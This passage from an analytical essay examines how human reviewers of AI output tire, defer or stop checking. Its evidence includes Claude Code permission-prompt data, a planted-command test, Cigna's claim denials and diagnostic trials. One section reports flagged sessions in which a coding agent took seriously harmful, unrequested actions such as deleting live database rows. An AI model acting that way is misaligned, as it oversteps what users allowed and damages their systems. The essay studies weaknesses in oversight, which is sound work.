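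In their account, clinicians reject the tool altogether once errors use up the budget. One called its output "untrustworthy garbage". Omissions are especially hard to check for. An incorrect dose appears in the generated note, but if the note leaves out that the patient mentioned chest pain, the doctor reviewing it has to remember that from the consultation.

Atiku and Olakotan's sample could mislead readers about what clinicians do when their attention runs out. They searched for phrases such as "did not renew" and "maintenance costs", which favour stories of failure, although they also looked for tools that had lasted. They acknowledge that people complain online more readily than they praise, and that they couldn't verify anyone's job. A clinician who had quietly stopped checking would also have less reason to post than one who had given up on the tool. The 39 incidents can therefore illustrate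 how checking becomes exhausting, but we can't use them to estimate how many clinicians respond by rejecting the tool and how many by approving its notes unread. Atiku and Olakotan also say that they found no measurable point at which checking stops working and could not determine whether fatigue made the notes unsafe.

The time AI saves may go to more work. Some workers' accounts fit Can and Nawabi's warning about higher targets. One clinician in the Reddit discussions described a job offer that included AI tools and an expectation of eventually seeing at least 21 patients a day. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that AI tools increased employees' workload and later their burnout.

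Tate and Yang give a similar account from New Zealand in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an opinion article. It draws on a panel discussion with people from industry but doesn't count or systematically compare their experiences. They write that someone who knows how to prompt an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They say the reviewer's share of the work has risen from about 20% to more than 80%.

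That reversal doesn't necessarily mean more work for the reviewer. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If writing now takes half an hour and reviewing still takes two hours, the split has gone from 80/20 to 20/80, but the reviewer's work hasn't changed. Her load grows only if she receives more reports or each one needs more correction. Tate and Yang say that both happen, and that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up.

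### Tension from being answerable

Reviewing AI output can be stressful even when the reviewer has plenty of time. Some of the stress may come from role ambiguity, which is associated with anxiety in ordinary jobs, but a reviewer who knows exactly what she is responsible for may also worry about that responsibility.

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports interviews in which software practitioners said they put extra effort into verifying, questioning and justifying AI output because they were accountable for it. The paper proposes that anxiety about accountability leads to a heavier mental load. One interviewee said that AI had not eased the mental load and that the results needed checking "line by line". This person also felt a need to do more because AI made more possible, so even one interviewee's exhaustion is hard to attribute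 to a single cause.

Clinicians also worry that they can't judge the system they are supposed to supervise. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) draws on roundtable discussions with 121 doctors and nurses who work with algorithms and 35 ethicists and software engineers. The discussions were part of a five-year anthropological project with interviews and hospital fieldwork in six countries. The publication is a short commentary, so it doesn't report how many participants held each view.

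Participants repeatedly complained that others expected them to understand the algorithms well enough to catch their mistakes. A professor of AI ethics asked whether anyone would hold a weatherman responsible for an error in the algorithm behind his forecast, and why doctors should be different. One possible difference is that a doctor can check the algorithm's output by examining the patient, whereas a weatherman can't observe tomorrow's weather in advance, but this applies only where the doctor has the time and an independent way to check.

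van Voorst fears that responsibility will gradually move from the people who design and buy the technology to the people who use it. More training is the obvious remedy, but it also takes time. A professor of cardiology in the Netherlands told her that staff attended training in large numbers to tick a box while their minds were already on the next patient. If that is common, the hospital will have a record that its reviewers are competent, and the reviewers will have gained another obligation.

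Shortening the queue would probably ease this tension, because a reviewer who has time to check has less to fear from signing, but it wouldn't help with faults she has no way to detect. The surveys and interviews here can't separate the effects of workload from those of signing by name. A researcher could do so by varying the number of cases and, independently, whether the reviewer's name appears on the decision, then measuring fatigue and anxiety under each arrangement.

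### The work that is left

Bedard and colleagues also found that people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had less burnout, with scores 15% lower according to The Decoder. The researchers describe burnout as mainly emotional and physical distress, and brain fry as acute mental fatigue from overtaxed attention and memory. A worker could therefore be less burnt out and still have brain fry.

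The effect on reviewers presumably depends on which part of the job the AI takes. The benefits officer might be glad never to type another standard paragraph about appeal rights. She might feel differently if the system also worked out what had happened in a complicated claim, leaving her to compare its figures with payslips all day. The survey result is encouraging about handing over tedious work, but it gives little reason for confidence about handing over the investigation as well. Even the encouraging result could have another explanation, since employers who let staff hand over tedious work may be better employers in other ways.

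There is little direct evidence on the loss of satisfying work. Tate and Yang report low job satisfaction and high turnover among expert reviewers in the organisations they spoke with, but those experts were also overloaded, and some were losing junior colleagues. Van Voorst describes nurses who worried when video calls replaced some of their home visits. On a visit, they could see from unwashed hair or a pile of dirty dishes that a patient needed more help. They added contact with patients to make up for what they couldn't see on camera, which improved care but took time. Their stated concern was the quality of care, so we can only guess whether they also missed the visits for their own sake.

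AI can also give people back work they had lost. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest proportional increase in pull requests after adopting AI tools, about 86%. The researchers' explanation is that managers who had written little code could now contribute more. They did not examine whether the managers enjoyed this work or how the extra code affected the colleagues who reviewed it.

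## Do reviewers approve without reviewing?

An approval rate can't show whether someone reviewed the items, as we saw with the two benefits officers who both approved 95% of their drafts. When errors are rarer, even perfect review and no review produce almost the same approval rate. If 1% of items are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and someone who presses "Approve" without reading approves 100%.

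Needless refusals can move the rate much further. Let *b* be the share of items that are bad, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the share of good items that she refuses by mistake. Her approval rate is then

1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

If 1% of the items are bad, a reviewer who rejects all of them and approves everything else has a 99% approval rate. A reviewer who approves every bad item but rejects 2% of the good ones has an approval rate of about 98%, so she can look stricter even though she catches nothing.

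The four invented reviewers below each see 1,000 items, of which 10 are bad.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything perfectly | 99% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | No refusals |
| Stops half the bad items and no good ones | 99.5% | 50% | 5 of 5 |
| Refuses whatever looks odd | 95% | 90% | 9 of 50 |

The catch rate separates the perfect reviewer from the rubber stamp, but a reviewer who refused all 1,000 items would also score 100%, so it helps to count how many overrides are correct as well. The reviewer who refuses whatever looks odd stops nine of the ten bad items, but 41 of her 50 refusals are mistakes. An employer might accept that if bad items do great harm, but probably not if each mistaken refusal delays somebody's rent.

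Time per item is easier to collect, and a very short time can show that the reviewer didn't read the whole file, since no one can read a claim file in two seconds. A long time is weaker evidence that they did, because the reviewer may have left the file open while answering the phone.

Calculating a reviewer's catch rate requires knowing which items were bad. Ordinary records leave out faults that nobody noticed, and the known faults are often few. If a reviewer catches five of ten bad items, her long-run catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 20% to 80%. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting errors in the items under review.

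### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for the user's permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's August announcement that an automated check would take over most of these approvals. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

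Reviewers may well approve without reviewing, but the 97% approval rate is weak evidence that they do. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse every dangerous one. Those refusals would make up only 0.1 of the 3 percentage points. The other 2.9 would be refusals of safe commands, perhaps because the user had thought of a better approach. If the same users stopped noticing danger altogether, the approval rate would rise from 97% to 97.1%.

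The rejected plans show that Claude Code users are willing to refuse. But a plan also gives them more to object to. A user may turn down a sound plan because she wanted a different feature, and saying so before the work starts wastes less effort than saying so afterwards. The gap between 3% and 39% could come from closer reading, a larger number of unsuitable proposals, or both.

The 97% also excludes actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. It also found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

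These settings make the approval rate harder to interpret. If a user exempts only harmless commands, the prompts she still sees are riskier on average, so a 97% approval rate is more worrying. If she exempts nearly everything, dangerous commands also run without human review and aren't counted in the 97%.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic also measured a catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

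Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

If testers refused safe prompts as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, about 3% would have stopped the dangerous command without recognising the danger. The early figure of 17% is well above that, so some testers were evidently reading, but the later figure of 5% is barely above it. This comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

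The same gap affects Anthropic's comparison with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands, but a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need the number of safe commands that each side stopped.

The number of prompts might not explain all of the drop within sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in each tester's session. If it appeared after a fixed time, for instance, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be those who clicked fastest, and they might have missed it just as often at the start.

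The headline figure also calls for caution because Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, and poor results for human review strengthened its case. It published the counts as well as the percentages, and an outside vendor recorded the decisions. But Anthropic decided what to measure and which results to put in a product announcement, so an independent team would need to repeat the study before anyone relied on the exact number.

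The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be on their own computers. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have thought that wiping a temporary computer didn't matter. They also had less reason to know which folders or databases were important. A programmer who has spent two years on a project might notice at once that a command would delete its customer records. Reviewers do sometimes refuse when they are responsible for a project. In a July 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, an open-source maintainer refused an AI agent's code.

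Other features of the study could have made the testers look better than ordinary users. The testers knew they were being evaluated. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas a real one might be hidden in a long line of harmless instructions. Regular users may also have answered thousands of prompts over several months.

It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, but the catch rate was so low that even a big correction would leave a serious problem. If programmers working on their own projects caught such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

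### Harm that got past the user

The study couldn't show what happens in real work, so Anthropic also looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0 for severity, while deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

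Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

The 6.3% is a share of flagged manual sessions, not of all manual sessions, so it doesn't show that manual approval was the riskier mode overall. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. At Anthropic's percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 automated sessions would contain serious unintended harm. The automated mode would then be slightly more dangerous overall, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions contained such harm. This happens whenever the systems flag automated sessions more than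 about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates.

People also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. If a programmer follows that advice, her manual sessions will include more opportunities for serious damage, however carefully she reads.

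The accounts that agreed to share data may differ from the rest, and the model that graded the sessions may have misjudged what users wanted. These problems would distort the comparison only if they affected the two modes differently. That is possible, but less obvious than the problem with the choice of mode.

The flagged sessions still provide some evidence about human review. In some of them, an agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't clearly asked for, even though the session ran under manual approval. Either the user failed to catch the action and approved it, or she had no chance to review it because one of her earlier settings had approved that whole class of actions.

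### Users who stop approving and start interrupting

Users who turn off permission prompts may still be paying attention. In February 2026, six months before the announcement about automated checks, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, based on millions of interactions with its agents. Its findings on users' level of experience come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow a whole session there but sees only separate actions by agents that other companies build on its models.

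New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with roughly 750 sessions of experience, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with about 5% for new users. A work step typically lasts around 45 seconds.

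Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people move from being in the loop to being on the loop. They stop reviewing each action and step in when they need to. That interpretation is reasonable, because a programmer who watches the agent's work and stops it when it goes wrong may do more real checking than a beginner who approves every prompt without reading.

However, users could interrupt more often without paying more attention. With manual approval, a user can object by refusing a prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is the main way left to object, so she will probably do it more often even if she watches no more closely. She may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as remembering another requirement.

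The rise in automatic approval doesn't show that trust grew by the same amount. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's default settings required approval for each action, so part of the shift may come from people changing the settings to match preferences they already had. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, which would make the experienced group look more trusting even if no individual had changed.

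To find out whether experienced users oversee the agent well, Anthropic would need to know how many of its harmful actions they stopped in time, which neither percentage measures. Interrupting works for a mistake that unfolds over several minutes or that the user can undo, but it's much less use against a command that deletes a database in a second. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible. A late interruption may therefore be good enough for most tasks, but permission prompts matter most for the few irreversible actions.

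### Doctors who listened and still followed the AI

A reviewer can fail by approving without looking, but she can also examine the evidence, reach the right answer, and then abandon it when the AI disagrees. In the second case, records of clicks and reading time would make her review look sound.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (doctors still working under supervision) and only 11 were experienced doctors.

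The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations to make it fail gradually. It was right about nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third, and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

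Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to listen, classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this requirement, a kind that psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help people notice and overrule the AI's mistakes.

On average, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there was also a correct override. Participants therefore had a catch rate of 58% in that block and followed the wrong recommendation 42% of the time. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison because participants had to classify every recording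 themselves, while a tester only had to press a button.

The participants' overrides weren't always improvements. In the first block, following the AI every time would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81%. On average, they must have overruled nearly one of the AI's nine correct recommendations, or more if some of them caught its one mistake. A hospital that counted only overrides might have concluded that the review was working.

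The group that judged first provides the clearest evidence that the AI led people away from right answers. Before these participants saw the AI's recommendations, their accuracy stayed roughly level across the four blocks. In the later blocks, their answers were less accurate after they saw the recommendations than before. They had already listened to the recordings and committed to an answer, so they were not approving without reviewing.

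Judging first didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who had judged first got 52% right, close to chance, while those who had seen the AI's recommendation first got 65%. Each group had 24 people and individuals differed widely, so the margin of error on that 13-point gap is roughly 14 points either way, too wide to establish that judging first does harm. Still, the trial doesn't support the idea that an independent first judgement is enough to protect people from a failing system.

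Few participants realised that the AI was getting worse. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the system had just been wrong ten times in a row.

The task was harder than it would be in a clinic in that participants couldn't examine the patient or look at other test results, and nearly half had no professional experience. It was easier in that they could replay each sound as often as they liked and had no other patients waiting. The blocks came in the same order for everyone, so order effects could have contributed to the decline, and the mismatched images make the last block difficult to interpret. A real system is also unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A smaller decline would do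 less damage per case but might be even harder to notice.

Doctors had trouble overruling wrong advice long before current AI systems existed. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. The 42% in the heart-sound trial falls within that range, so the result is less likely to be due entirely to inexperienced participants or the strange final block.

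People can also follow an AI system when no answer is clearly wrong. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there had been two options, they would have chosen it about half the time without the agent's influence.

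Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since an analyst loses little by accepting whichever method it favors if both are equally good. But the result casts doubt on what her sign-off means, because a client may assume she chose the method from experience. If many analysts use the same agent, the methods it favors could also replace the variety of choices they would have made separately.

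### The Cigna claims case

The Cigna case is older and involves much simpler technology, but it shows why it is useful to measure the time spent on each item. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed off on refusals to pay for tests and treatments. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared each claim with a list of the procedures that Cigna accepted for particular conditions. If a claim didn't match the list, the system sent it to a company doctor for denial.

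According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even at one minute per claim, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

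Cigna told the reporters that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx worked and when Cigna used it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

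The speed of the sign-offs doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a denial can be correct even if nobody examined it. Muney said that the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. The reporters described one clear mistake, though one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, one of its own doctors upheld the refusal on appeal, and an independent reviewer then decided that the test had been medically necessary.

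Counting successful appeals wouldn't show how many denials were wrong. Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 1,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, the appeals would reveal at most 50 of the errors, and the other 950 would look like correct decisions in the insurer's records.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, relying partly on health plans that promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used its algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that a plan with this wording doesn't let an algorithm make the decision, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

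That ruling interpreted the wording of the plans. It didn't establish what the doctors had done, because a court considering a request to dismiss a case generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The judge also dismissed large parts of the case, including all the claims for unpaid benefits. Those claims failed partly because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

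Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials came with a separate letter and that these patients' insurance claims had no such letter. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not handled their claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the surviving legal claims concerned unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests.

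In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had violated the federal law on employee benefits. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little for judging the review, because a doctor can sign a batch of denials unread whether it comes from a language model or a simple list.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides were also coordinating witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. On 30 October, the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a court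 may not decide for more than a year how much reviewing Cigna's doctors did.

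## Why do reviewers stop checking?

The benefits officer may stop opening claim files because she is bored, rushed, out of practice or unhappy, or because she has noticed that checking takes more time than it saves. The last explanation is a useful place to start because it would apply even to an alert, skilled officer with a short queue.

### When a check doesn't pay

Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss the reviewer bears if a faulty draft goes out, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays for her if

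*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 1% of draft letters contain an error, and a two-minute check finds half of the errors. When a faulty letter goes out, the officer spends an average of an hour on the complaint and the correction. The check therefore saves her an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.3 minutes, which is less than the two minutes it takes, so she skips it. Her agency loses far more from a faulty letter, say the equivalent of 6,000 minutes of staff time in appeals and repayments. The same check saves the agency an average of 30 minutes, so it wants her to do it.

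Over a day of eighty drafts, the officer saves 160 minutes by skipping the checks and can expect to lose 24 minutes to errors they would have caught. The agency can expect to lose 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, to the same errors. Checking would be worth her while only if each faulty letter took up more than 400 minutes of her time, or if more than about 6.7% of drafts were wrong. Getting better at checking wouldn't be enough, since a two-minute check that found every error would still save her only 0.6 minutes.

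Skipping the check can therefore be a reasonable response to a badly designed job, if we count only what the officer herself gains and loses. If she also cares about the claimant who can't pay the rent, she has a reason to check that doesn't come from her employer, and many reviewers presumably do check for reasons like this. Legal liability could also raise *L*.

Reviewers have less reason to check a more accurate AI system, because each check takes the same effort but is less likely to find an error. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, nobody can see how hard the reviewer works, and her pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct. If the AI system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who does nothing still collects 99% of any bonus for correct outputs.

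As an AI system's error rate *p* falls, a flat bonus for each correct output must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p* to keep a reviewer's effort above a given level. Suppose her chance of catching an error equals her effort *e*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that effort costs her *e*²/2 in the same units as the bonus. With a bonus of *R*, her best choice is *e* = *Rp*. To get half of full effort, an employer must set *R* at 5 if the system errs 10% of the time, 50 at 1%, and 500 at 0.1%. More elaborate payment rules might slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues show that no rule based only on accuracy can stop it.

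Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, says that rational leaders may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It also says that oversight costs less when people can tell where the system is likely to fail. For example, suppose all the errors in the officer's drafts are in the tenth that involve foreign pensions. Then 10% of those drafts are wrong, and checking one saves her three minutes. She would check those eight drafts a day and skip the other 72, even though the overall error rate is still 1%.

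These are models of a rational worker who knows the error rate. The officer has to guess it, largely from the errors she catches. If she skips most checks and nobody tells her what she missed, she will probably underestimate the rate and skip even more. She is also salaried, so a theorem about bonuses applies to her only loosely.

Experiments suggest that money affects what people choose to look at. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied lending decisions that participants made using an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the system penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial, which suggests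 that they didn't want to have to choose between their bonus and their conscience. Raising reviewers' stake in the result can therefore give them a reason to avoid information about how the AI reached its output.

The effort that checking takes also affects whether reviewers do it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI system's answer to a reading task by doing the task themselves or by examining the system's summary and explanation. Both methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer. An explanation in the officer's draft would save her effort only if she could verify it without going through the whole file.

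### Rare errors

Reviewers who want to find errors can also become less attentive when errors are rare, in which case *d* falls along with *p*. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded review, cites earlier research in which reviewers checked less when errors were rare and missed a disproportionate share of them.

That doesn't necessarily make a better AI system more dangerous. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the officer's attention slips so far that she catches only 40% of errors instead of 70%. In 1,000 drafts, she would still miss fewer errors, 6 instead of 15. Naito replies that an organisation with a more accurate system may also use it to produce more. If the agency sent out three times as many letters, she would miss 18 errors.

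An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters rated 44 job applicants on their mathematical ability, seems to show that people pay less attention when they work with AI. In Ethan Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI system became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality system or none. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes and questions that account, so the experiment is best treated as suggestive. The heart-sound trial is no clearer on this point, because every participant was told that the system was highly accurate.

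People don't always relax when a system is reliable. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described fact-checkers who could see an AI system's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. They sometimes overruled the system even when its estimate was 95%, and when it was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. An employer who assumed that these fact-checkers were rubber-stamping would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

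A higher reward for checking would help show whether the officer is choosing to skip checks or losing attention. If she skips them because they aren't worth the effort, she should start again as soon as the reward makes them worthwhile. A bonus might also help for a while if her mind wanders after an hour of faultless drafts, but she can't simply decide to stay alert all afternoon.

### Lost practice

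Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company automates a job and leaves the people who did it to watch the machine and take over when it fails. In Naito's summary, human minds are least suited to monitoring a system that usually works and intervening when it fails in unfamiliar ways. Taking over also requires skill, which people keep by practising. Because the machine now handles the routine cases, an operator may be out of practice when she has to deal with an unusually hard one.

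Sterz and colleagues also mention the irony that organisations often introduce AI systems to improve on human experts and then appoint the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

After three years of approving drafts, the benefits officer may have worked out very few claims herself. She could still spot a missing payslip, but she might no longer know what a normal self-employed claim looks like, so she might miss an odd figure. If lost practice is the problem, catch rates should fall over months or years, and fall most on unusual cases. Giving her more time wouldn't restore them at once. The loss of skill might also reduce her effort, since she might stop opening files if she no longer learns much from them.

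Bainbridge's argument about lost skill comes from industrial automation, and short experiments on AI reviewers can't test it properly. Mollick writes that Dell'Acqua's recruiters became "less skilled in their own judgment", but 44 applications seem too few for anyone to lose a professional skill. In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged first still had their skill at the end, but they gave up right answers when the system disagreed. To test the argument, researchers would need to follow reviewers for years and compare those who regularly decide cases unaided with those who don't.

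### Explanations that persuade

A reviewer may also stop early because a well-written output makes her feel she already understands the case. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, argue that the ease of reading fluent AI text inflates people's scores for the ideas in it, whatever their quality. They also argue that recommendations with written rationales lead evaluators to verify less.

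*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI rationales affect people screening real proposals. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, on its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, decided which of 48 entries were good enough for the next round. They worked with no AI help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of these three conditions, assigned at random.

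With AI assistance, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Seeing a rationale for the AI's recommendation made evaluators follow it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. Experts and non-experts were affected similarly.

A later analysis of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and finds that AI assistance made evaluators 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it advised rejection. The working-paper abstract gives the increase as 19 percentage points, a much larger effect. A blog post by the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports agreement of about 75% in both AI conditions and 54% without AI. If those figures are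 right, the increase must be in percentage points. Evaluators who never saw the recommendations would still have agreed with them more than half the time, so most of the agreement in the AI groups needn't have come from deference.

Much of the extra agreement with the AI was apparently not a mistake. In both 2025 abstracts, evaluators with AI assistance made better decisions than those without, judged against in-depth expert assessments, so following the AI more often helped them on average. The rationales are harder to defend, because they increased compliance without further improving decisions. Any additional correct decisions must have been offset by additional mistakes.

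*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. Recommendations improved decisions when given alone, but not when given with rationales. Evaluators who saw rationales agreed with the AI in rejecting more entries that the expert panel wanted to advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice.

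That standard is a human judgement. The panel had four members, according to Okoone, and they couldn't know which ventures would improve anyone's health. The experiment also includes thousands of decisions but only 48 entries. If the AI gave wrong advice on 12 entries, all the experiment's evidence about wrong advice comes from those 12.

Agreement with the AI doesn't prove that evaluators stopped checking. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse clicks and found that people who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, particularly when they saw a rationale. Looking closely may have led them to find faults. Lane and colleagues also consider it possible that these people already disagreed and were looking for a reason to override the AI.

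Mistaken agreement is easier to identify when a task has known answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people recruited online a table of facts about a person. Depending on their group, participants decided whether the person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three-quarters also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time.

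Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but explanations made people rely on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. For example, suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. A participant who follows it in 60 of those 70, and in 15 of the 30 it gets wrong, scores 75. If an explanation leads her to follow it in three more cases of each kind, she gains three right answers and loses three others, so her score is still 75. Her employer would see no change in accuracy, even though she had become worse at noticing the AI's errors.

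The effect on reliance was small, and the participants were members of the public who earned $5 and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Professional reviewers may know more about the cases, but they rarely get such quick feedback. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

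Among the possible reasons reviewers stop checking, persuasive explanations have some of the best direct evidence from people working with AI. The evidence that fluency alone has this effect is weaker. Explanations add reasons as well as fluent wording, so it's hard to separate the two effects, and making explanations more persuasive didn't clearly reduce accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

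### Habit

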